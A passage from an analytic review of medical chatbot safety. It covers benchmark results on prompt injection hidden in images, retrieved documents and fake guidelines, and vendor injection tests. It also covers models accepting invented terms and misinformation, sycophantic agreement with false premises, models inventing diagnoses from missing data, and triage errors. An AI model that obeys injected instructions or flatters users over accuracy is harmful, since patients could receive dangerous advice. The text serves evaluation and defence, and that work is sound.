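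For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text in the image worked about as well as large, clear text. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of cancers when the text was faint, which is fewer than it missed with no attack. This difference is probably due to chance, because an attack is unlikely to improve detection and results from 18 images can be noisy.

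These models would have been unsafe to rely on even without an attacker, since the best of them missed about one cancer in six. All four are also old now. The important finding for chatbot design is that an image can contain an instruction that the person sending it doesn't notice. A patient who photographs a printed page cannot be sure it contains no hidden instructions, and neither can a hospital that receives a scan from an outside clinic.

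### Instructions in retrieved documents

In most of the attacks so far, the instruction was in the user's own input. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compares that route with instructions in documents that the software retrieves. MPIB, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, is a standard set of test cases created by a different team from the one that ran the thalidomide test.

The benchmark contains 9,697 cases, but most are ordinary or deliberately vague medical questions with no attack. Only 644 cases have an injection in the user's message, and 582 have one in a document. The published results come from a held-out tenth of the benchmark, so each model was tested on 67 attacks in the user's message and 64 in a document.

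A separate language model graded each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic), where 2 means the answer could mislead and 3 means it could cause serious harm. Across 13 openly available models with no added defences, direct attacks produced answers that could cause serious harm in 64% to 98% of cases, and attacks carried in documents did so in 2% to 64%.

The direct attacks and the attacks through documents involve different medical tasks, so injected documents are not necessarily less dangerous. Of the 644 direct attacks, 600 are about emergencies, where bad advice can easily kill. Nearly all of the attacks through documents are about whether doctors should follow the findings of a research paper, where a wrong answer is less likely to count as serious. A fair comparison would put the same instruction in the message and in the document and ask the same question each time.

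MPIB also starts from the point at which the harmful document is already in the context. For a real chatbot, the risk is

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(harm | retrieved),

and MPIB measures only the second factor. In a side check, three search programs consistently ranked the harmful document among the top three, but each had only ten documents to choose from. A leaflet chatbot that loads one approved leaflet for each medicine keeps the first factor very low, unless someone has changed its copy of the leaflet. If a chatbot searches the open web, it could be much higher.

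Many of the attacks placed in documents contain false information rather than instructions to the model, such as inflated evidence, invented citations, old findings presented as new, or a slightly raised dose. The benchmark's rates for documents therefore combine the effects of injected instructions and false information.

### Attack success and clinical harm

MPIB reports clinical harm separately from attack success because an attack can change an answer without doing much damage. In one example, a study finds that home visits and phone calls help tuberculosis patients keep to their treatment, but a false editor's note tells clinicians not to recommend the visits or calls. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B repeated the note's advice, while the larger Qwen-2.5-72B detected that the note contradicted the study. The smaller model's error would harm a patient far less than a tenfold overdose would.

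The benchmark calculates both measures from the judge's grades. Let *N* be the number of attacks and *sᵢ* the grade of answer *i*. The harm rate at threshold *k* is

H(*k*) = (number of answers with *sᵢ* ≥ *k*) / *N*.

Lee, Jang and Choi report an attack success rate, H(2), which is the share of answers that were misleading or worse, and a clinical harm event rate, H(3), which is the share that could have caused serious harm. For Qwen-2.5-32B under attacks delivered in documents, H(2) was 59.4% (38 of 64 answers) and H(3) was 1.6% (one answer). A developer would overestimate the danger to patients by looking only at H(2), and would miss the other 37 misleading answers by looking only at H(3).

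H(2) counts any answer bad enough to reach grade 2, including mistakes the model would have made anyway, so it does not show whether the model followed the injected text. Lee and colleagues could separate these mistakes from the effects of the injection with their controls, but the main MPIB results do not include a run of each attacked question without the attack.

The rates also depend heavily on the judge. The main judge found serious harm in 60% of Qwen-2.5-72B's answers under direct attack, counting only answers for which it returned a readable grade. Two other judge models found none. Two doctors who graded a sample of 300 answers agreed with each other on serious harm 97.3% of the time, but this did not establish that the main judge agreed with them. Another judge, Llama-3.1-70B, put the models in a similar order, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

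The judge often failed to return a readable grade, and the benchmark counts each such failure as the worst possible harm. This rule is cautious, but it can distort the results. Meditron-7B, a medical model, has a published serious harm rate of 98.5% under direct attack. The figures in the appendix imply that the judge returned readable grades for only eight of the model's 67 answers, and that seven of the eight were serious. The other 59 answers were counted as harmful only because the judge returned no readable grade.

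Lee, Jang and Choi also tested two leading commercial models in July 2026. Direct attacks produced serious harm in 62.7% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 70.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks delivered through documents produced none for either model, though zero in 64 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Both models refused to answer about 80% of the questions that came with a harmful document. The judge nevertheless gave 40.6% of GPT-5.5's answers a grade of 2 or above, so at least a fifth of its answers counted both as refusals and as misleading. Either the judge graded these answers oddly or the refusals contained bad advice. A refusal also leaves the patient without an answer to her question.

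### Tests of newer models

Companies now publish their own injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Many of these tests use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security company. They measure whether an attacker succeeds at least once in a fixed number of attempts.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's injection results. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

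| Model | Company that published the result | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anthropic | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, so the two companies cannot have run exactly the same test. Comparing models within one company's results is safer than comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%. Each company's results show a large improvement in its newer model.

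The number of attempts makes a great difference. Late in 2025, Gray Swan's attacks beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

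The measured 63% is much lower, which suggests that some situations were easy to attack while nearly every attack failed in others. Attackers will look for the easy situations. An attacker who poisons a web page that a medical chatbot retrieves also gets a new attempt with every patient whose question brings up that page.

Whether hidden instructions succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

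Some of the best results also depend on safeguards that the company adds around the model. According to VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.8 system card, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, in tests of Anthropic's own software. A developer who uses the same model in a medical chatbot needs to find out which of those safeguards come with it.

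GPT-6 Astra's results in OpenAI's internal tests are better than its Gray Swan result. The model resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside content, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. An automated attacker called GPT-Red produced these tests. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model, so Astra may be better prepared for these tests than for an unfamiliar attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

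It is uncertain how far these improvements carry over to medical advice. The Gray Swan tests that OpenAI describes concern agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action such as stealing data, destroying files or making an unauthorised payment. To pass on injected medical advice, a model only has to write a plausible paragraph, and nothing in that paragraph looks like a security breach.

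The tests in which users try to override instructions are closer to how a medical chatbot is used, but they all involve a conflict between the user and the developer. If the developer has told the leaflet chatbot to answer only from the leaflet, an injected recommendation of another drug breaks that rule, and a model with Astra's training should be good at refusing it. But if the developer has written no rule about the drug, a fake guideline in the patient's message doesn't contradict any instruction, and the model needs medical knowledge to reject it.

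GPT-5.5's results show that one kind of test may reveal little about the other. In Anthropic's results, attackers given 15 attempts redirected it at least once about a fifth of the time. In MPIB, it gave seriously harmful answers in none of the 64 cases where documents contained harmful content, but in 42 of the 67 cases where the injection was in the user's message. The judge that counted these answers may well be too severe.

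## False or missing information without any instruction

A model could ignore every injected instruction and still give dangerous advice. Training it to put the developer's instructions above the user's does not help it judge whether a statement is true or notice that a patient has left something out.

To help a patient, a medical chatbot also has to accept most of what she tells it, because it cannot check details such as her age, whether she has asthma or whether she takes other medicines. It can check a claim about a medicine against the leaflet or what it learned in training. Several teams have measured how often models do this without being asked.

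### Invented medical terms

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested six models on 300 cases written by doctors. Each case contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The researchers counted a failure whenever a model treated the detail as real and elaborated on it.

Without a warning that the information might be inaccurate, the models failed in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. GPT-4o did best overall. Adding a short warning to the prompt lowered the failure rate, but it stayed high. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later ran the same kind of test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks*.

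| Model | Failures without the warning | Failures with the warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 88% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o without a warning to be careful in the prompt, and much better with one. It could evidently question most of the invented terms, but usually did so only when warned.

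A developer can easily add such a warning to the chatbot's standing instructions. But a model that flags every unfamiliar term as possibly false would score perfectly on this test and be useless to a patient with a rare disease, so the developer should also test the warning on real but unusual terms.

Models sometimes go along with a false premise even when they have the knowledge to reject it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that its researchers saw this in models such as GPT-4. They attribute it to sycophancy, a tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, and found that further training reduced it.

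*AdversaRiskQA* (2026) reports more encouraging results on questions from high-risk fields that contained planted misinformation. The 80-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 94.7% accuracy, excluding meaningless responses, and GPT-5 also scored consistently well. GPT-5 may have done better here than with invented diseases, perhaps because it has learned facts that contradict false claims about real diseases but none that contradict an invented one.

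The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes the Mount Sinai experiment with invented terms as unlike real use, because the researchers misrepresented the facts on purpose. Few patients would make up a laboratory test, but patients do misremember the names of tests, and some will have read online about a disease like bixonimania.

A simple count of failures also gives a harmless remark about a fictitious test the same weight as a treatment plan built on one. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) instead sort errors by what a clinician who acted on them would do. They test five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which name something that does not exist.

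### False advice in a hospital note

In February 2026, a Mount Sinai team published a much larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, all containing health misinformation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, but a commentary in the journal, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, gives the larger figures. The model families included ChatGPT, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral, according to *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media*.

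The misinformation came in three kinds of text. Some prompts used discussions from social media and public forums. Others used real discharge notes, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, with one false recommendation added. The rest used 300 simulated cases that doctors had checked. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives the example of a discharge note for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, where the added advice was to "drink cold milk".

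Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false advice in discharge notes more often than false claims from social media. The claims differed as well as the wording, so this doesn't prove that the clinical wording made the difference. Many health myths on social media are well known, and a model's training data will have included corrections of them, but it is unlikely to have included a correction of a recommendation that the researchers had just made up. Researchers would need to write the same false claim in both styles to isolate the effect of wording.

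In the study's other, better-controlled comparison, the researchers presented each claim once in neutral form and ten times with a logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning or a hasty generalisation. The claim stayed the same, so any difference came from the argument around it. Most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept the claim. The exceptions were the appeal to authority (citing an expert's endorsement) and the slippery slope (warning that one step will lead to disaster).

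These results probably reflect the models' training text. Online, false claims often come with weak arguments and replies pointing out the mistakes. Discharge notes mostly contain sound advice, with no replies disputing it. A model trained on such text will be less likely to accept a badly argued claim than a calm, specific recommendation in a doctor's style. An appeal to authority makes a claim look more like that kind of recommendation. The attackers' fake guidelines described earlier also imitate that style.

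Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims, with some exceptions. Telling a model to distrust clinical notes won't solve the problem, because most of what the notes contain is correct and the patient's safety may depend on it. If a chatbot reads linked health records, a doctor's honest mistake will reach it in the form these models were most likely to accept.

### What gets lost between patient and model

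In the studies above, researchers wrote the whole prompt, whereas patients write their own and often don't know which details matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a patient at home with symptoms, and agreed on the right level of care for each. There were five levels, from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could indicate.

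The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants read a scenario, looked for help, then chose a level of care and named the conditions that had led them to choose it. Each group produced 600 responses.

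The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
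|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose the level of care. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

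The drop from the first row of the table to the second was largely because the models received less information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed, and in only seven of those did the participant mention more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

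The drop from the second row to the third happened after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. Some relied on the model's manner, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

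Standard tests did not predict these failures. The researchers gave the models medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores were unrelated to the real participants' scores. The evaluation of the history-taking chatbot and the main injection experiment also used simulated patients, who may have given more complete accounts than real patients would.

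The trial ran between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users will benefit. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario. Someone who is really ill knows their symptoms without having to read them, but may be frightened or confused.

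### Two accounts of one headache

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can quickly be fatal.

Two participants described this scenario to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care.

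Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency because the two messages were very similar. But the difference between them matters to a doctor, because a sudden, severe headache is the typical sign of this kind of bleeding. That was a good reason to treat the second account as more urgent.

The advice to the first participant was still dangerous given the information the model had. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, another emergency, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. A careful doctor would have asked how quickly the headache began, and the participant could have answered in one word.

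Two conversations are not enough to show that omitting the word "suddenly" caused the different advice. The messages differed in other small ways, and a model's answers vary from run to run. Researchers could test this by sending the same message many times with the word and many times without it.

The diagnosis chatbot's summary could also leave out the word "suddenly", as the first participant did. If it shortens "suddenly got a terrible headache" to "severe headache", the doctor won't learn from it that the headache began suddenly.

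### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it assesses how urgently patients need care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in its "thinking" mode.

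The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They tested each of the 60 texts in 16 variations, producing 960 responses. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, whether someone had exaggerated or minimized the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

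In clear emergencies, the chatbot recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Advising less urgent care than a patient needs is called under-triage. News reports featured the 52% figure prominently, but it comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers separately tested the chatbot on stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), and it missed none of them.

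| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 128 | 0 |

If the textbook emergencies are included, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Both percentages depend heavily on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The study does show that the chatbot repeatedly failed on an asthma attack that doctors considered an emergency.

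The asthma failures occurred even though the model had the relevant information. In one answer, it wrote that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. It then wrote that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure, and that he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model recognises classic emergencies but does poorly when the danger lies in how the illness will develop.

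In diabetic ketoacidosis, adding correct test results seems to have made the advice worse. When the chatbot had only the symptoms, it always sent the patient to the emergency department, but when it also had the results, it failed to do so in five of 16 responses. In one of those five, it described normal potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring. The numbers are small, and across both illnesses the effect of test results could be due to chance.

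Test results also changed how the chatbot responded to a patient with suicidal thoughts. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the account contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger he was in.

The chatbot recommended a doctor's appointment in 65% of cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home, but it never sent any of these patients to the emergency department. Unnecessary appointments waste time and money, but they are much less dangerous than a missed emergency.

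### A friend who says it's nothing serious

Some variations included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and others included a false alarm. These are examples of anchoring, in which an early suggestion biases a judgement towards it. A friend's remark contains no instruction to the model, and the patient may report it truthfully even though the friend is wrong.

The remarks had a significant effect only in borderline cases, where the doctors considered two neighbouring levels of care reasonable. The chatbot's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 borderline responses with a remark (13.3%) and in 8 of 240 without one (3.3%).

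Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the raw counts give

(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5.

The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios. The probability that a patient would receive a different recommendation rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%, not 11.7-fold.

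Some of the remarks were false alarms, so reassurance did not cause all of the shifts. Just over half of the 40 shifts (21) were towards less urgent care, counting the eight that occurred without any remark. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. The study is therefore good evidence that a friend's opinion can change a close decision, but it does not show that reassurance made the chatbot miss clear emergencies.

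### OpenAI's position

OpenAI said in a news release that ChatGPT Health "isn’t intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). This statement does not dispute the test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people will use such a tool to decide how urgently they need care, whatever the disclaimer. They also quote OpenAI's launch announcement that the tool can "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

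OpenAI could more reasonably object to the format of the test. The chatbot had to pick one of four options after a single message, so it couldn't ask a question or tell the patient what to do if the symptoms got worse. A real conversation might have gone better. Citing the Oxford trial, Ramaswamy and colleagues expect it to go worse, because real patients give less complete accounts than the researchers did. Only tests with real users can settle this.

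### Triage by newer models

A later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on patients' questions about breathing problems.

| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all responses | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk responses | 4 of 50 (8%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
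| Severe under-triage, high-risk responses | 1 of 50 (2%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Named every warning sign, high-risk responses | 44 of 50 (88%) | 39 of 50 (78%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

These rates are much lower than 52%, but the two studies used different questions and scoring, so the difference doesn't show how much the models have improved. A fair comparison would require running the original asthma and diabetes scenarios on the newer models. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in one out of 12 or 13 high-risk responses, and even that rate would be a serious problem for a service with many users. As in the ChatGPT Health test, researchers assessed the models' answers but did not measure what patients would have done with them.

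### Diagnosis before the tests are done

At the start of an illness, even a patient who tells the model everything has no test results to give it yet. At this stage, a doctor lists the conditions that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis) and then orders tests to narrow the list.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. They presented each case in stages, asking first for a differential diagnosis, then for the right tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan.

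The models did worst on the differential diagnosis, where the failure rate often exceeded 80%. They did best on the final diagnosis, when most of the evidence was available. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

The 80% figure sounds worse than it is. The questions asked the model to select every correct option, and an answer counted as a failure unless it was completely right. Suppose a question offers ten possible conditions and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all ten right is

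0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20,

so it would fail 80% of such questions while being right about most of the conditions. The models' average accuracy over all stages was in fact between 81% and 90%. But a strict measure still has some value here, because the one condition missing from the list may be the one that kills the patient.

The researchers also combined the five types of question into one score, called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy on each type along one of five axes and measure the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible area. If the accuracies, in order around the chart, are *a*₁ to *a*₅, the score is

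(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

The formula multiplies accuracies together, so a model that is 88% accurate on every type scores only about 0.77. The best model, Grok 4, scored 0.78, which corresponds to about 88% accuracy, not 78%.

Rao and colleagues turned off web search and the optional reasoning settings that let a model work through a problem at length before answering. Both choices probably lowered the scores. However, the cases come from a public website, so some models may have seen them in training, which would raise the scores. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

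The diagnosis chatbot's model writes its summary at this stage, so if it settles on one explanation too soon, it may leave out symptoms that point to another.

A model may also guess when information is missing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes an experiment in which Siddharth Vohra, a master's student, asked models about a medical image without providing it. In 18% of cases, the models made up a diagnosis from the patient's age, sex and race instead of asking for the image. When asked about a chest X-ray of a young Black patient, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, about 77% of the time.

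Ordinary software can prevent this mistake by checking that a photograph has arrived before the model answers. It can also require the patient to fill in a field for other illnesses and medicines. But it can't check whether her list is complete, or whether she would have described her headache differently if asked how it began.

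## What counts as a correct answer from a leaflet

A leaflet chatbot can take every word from the leaflet and still mislead a patient. A correct answer has to meet four separate requirements:

- The leaflet supports the answer: every statement about the medicine appears in the leaflet or follows directly from it.
- The answer omits nothing the patient needs, meaning nothing that would change what she ought to do.
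- It keeps the leaflet's uncertainty, so a possible side effect stays possible, at the frequency the leaflet gives.
- It stays within what the service may lawfully tell the public.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list legal requirements for the leaflet chatbot that concern support, uncertainty and lawfulness. The list has no rule against omissions, although they recognise elsewhere that a user could get the model to leave out the contraindications.

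A leaflet can support a false answer, as the faulty loperamide leaflet did about how to take the tablets. Working out whether a leaflet supports an answer can also take some reasoning. If a leaflet has a warning for people with liver disease and the patient has cirrhosis, the warning applies to her even if the leaflet never mentions cirrhosis. If the leaflet names only cirrhosis and she mentions "liver disease", the chatbot has to ask which kind she has.

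### "Will I feel nauseous?"

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a chatbot must not answer "No" to this question if the leaflet lists even a slight chance of nausea. "Yes" would be wrong too. The correct answer is the chance itself, which EU leaflets express in standard bands:

| Band | People who have the side effect | Usual wording in the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | may affect more than 1 in 10 people |
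| Common | At least 1 in 100 but fewer than 1 in 10 | may affect up to 1 in 10 people |
| Uncommon | At least 1 in 1,000 but fewer than 1 in 100 | may affect up to 1 in 100 people |
| Rare | At least 1 in 10,000 but fewer than 1 in 1,000 | may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people |
| Not known | No estimate is possible | frequency cannot be estimated from the available data |

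If the leaflet lists nausea as uncommon, a chatbot that answers "No" when patients ask whether they will feel sick is right for more than 99 in 100 of them. A test that compared the answer with what happened to each patient would score it very highly, even though the patients who did feel sick would have had no warning. Testers should instead compare the answer with the frequency band in the leaflet.

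The chatbot should give the numbers as well as the name of the frequency band. In everyday English, a "common" side effect sounds like one that most people get, but in a leaflet it may affect only 1 person in 100. A model could also easily paraphrase "not known" as "rare", when "not known" means that nobody has been able to estimate the frequency.

Summaries can distort the frequencies as well. Suppose a leaflet lists ten uncommon side effects, each affecting just under 1 patient in 100, independently of the others. The share of patients who get at least one of them is about

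1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

A summary that "side effects are uncommon" would then be wrong by the leaflet's own scale, because 9.6% falls in the "common" band.

### Sertraline and paracetamol

In the other example, a patient who takes sertraline, an antidepressant, asks whether she can take paracetamol for a headache. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that even telling her to ask a doctor "could be problematic", because it is medical advice and cannot be derived from the leaflet.

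There is a good case for a rule this strict. If every sentence has to come from the leaflet, the developer can check each one against a text that a regulator approved, and the model is not allowed to add advice from memory. Models often get these details wrong when they answer from memory. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about US drug labels without showing them the labels. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 29% of the questions about a single section of a label and 45% of those that combined two sections. A developer may also hope that a service that only repeats leaflets will avoid the rules for medical devices.

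But the rule is dangerous if it leaves the patient without an answer. She might take ibuprofen instead of paracetamol, which doctors generally consider suitable for people on sertraline, and ibuprofen raises their risk of bleeding. A ban on all advice from outside the source text would also have stopped PC Chat from telling the reporter with chest pains to call 911.

The objection to "ask a doctor" is weak for European leaflets because Article 59 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires each one to recommend consulting a doctor or pharmacist about anything unclear in the use of the medicine. The standard EU template also asks patients to tell their doctor or pharmacist about any other medicine they take or might take. The chatbot can therefore quote the leaflet when it refers a patient to a pharmacist.

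A complete answer would also mention that sertraline leaflets list headache as a very common side effect, so the medicine itself may be the cause. It would add that the leaflets list ibuprofen among the medicines to discuss with a doctor, which matters to someone looking for a painkiller. An answer that said only that the leaflet does not mention paracetamol would be true but incomplete.

For emergencies, and wherever the leaflet has no suitable wording, the developer could have a pharmacist and a lawyer approve a few fixed messages. The model would choose among them without rewriting them. This keeps the main advantage of the strict rule, because someone has checked every sentence before a patient reads it.

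### Trade names and competitors

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the law may forbid, for example, remarks about competitors or the use of trade names. Their only source for the point about trade names is a Wikipedia article on drug names.

A general ban on trade names would make no sense in the EU, because leaflets there often have a trade name at the top. It would also be unsafe, because many patients know their medicines only by brand. If a patient who takes paracetamol asks about a branded cold remedy that also contains it, the chatbot has to recognise the brand name to warn her about a double dose. To do that, it needs a list of brands and their ingredients, which the leaflet does not contain.

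The claim about competitors has a firmer basis in advertising law. The directive bans advertising prescription medicines to the public. For medicines that companies may advertise, Article 90 forbids any suggestion that one works better than, or as well as, another treatment. A drug company's chatbot that recommended its product over a rival's could easily break these rules. A neutral statement from the leaflet about an interaction with another company's medicine makes no such recommendation. In the United States, companies may advertise prescription drugs to the public by name, so a developer there faces different limits.

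In *MSD Sharp & Dohme v Merckle* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may publish the complete, literal text of an approved leaflet on its website for people who look for it. The company may not publish information that it has selected or rewritten if only an advertising purpose can explain the changes. A chatbot selects and rewrites by design, but answering a patient's question is a purpose other than advertising, so the ruling does not prohibit leaflet chatbots. However, a company would struggle to defend a chatbot that described a medicine's benefits and left out its side effects.

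### When the leaflet does not mention a condition

If a leaflet is correct, the medicine is dangerous for people with the conditions the leaflet warns about, but the medicine may also be dangerous for people with conditions the leaflet does not mention. Perhaps nobody has studied the medicine in such patients, or the leaflet uses another name for the condition, or doctors discovered the risk after the company wrote the text.

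The absence of a warning is still some evidence that a medicine is safe, and that evidence is stronger when the leaflet covers the patient's kind of condition more thoroughly. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the conditions patients ask about makes a medicine unsafe. If the leaflet lists 95% of the dangerous ones, a condition it does not list has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dangerous. If it lists only 20%, as might happen with rare diseases, the chance is about 1 in 125. A chatbot cannot determine how complete the leaflet is. It should tell the patient that the leaflet does not mention her condition, and that this does not mean the medicine is safe for her.

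*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested how much a drug's label helps models identify the conditions that make the drug unsafe. Each question offered five related diseases and a sixth option for saying there was not enough information. Three small open models answered each question twice, once with a passage drawn from Wikipedia and research abstracts and once with a passage from the drug's US label.

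| Does the label name the condition? | Questions | Accuracy with general text | Accuracy with label text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 135 | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| No | 211 | 17.1% | 12.2% |

The label raised accuracy considerably when it contained the answer and lowered it slightly when it did not. The drop is less worrying than it looks because only the right disease counted as correct. A model that chose "not enough information" got no credit, although a leaflet chatbot should choose that when its text lacks the answer.

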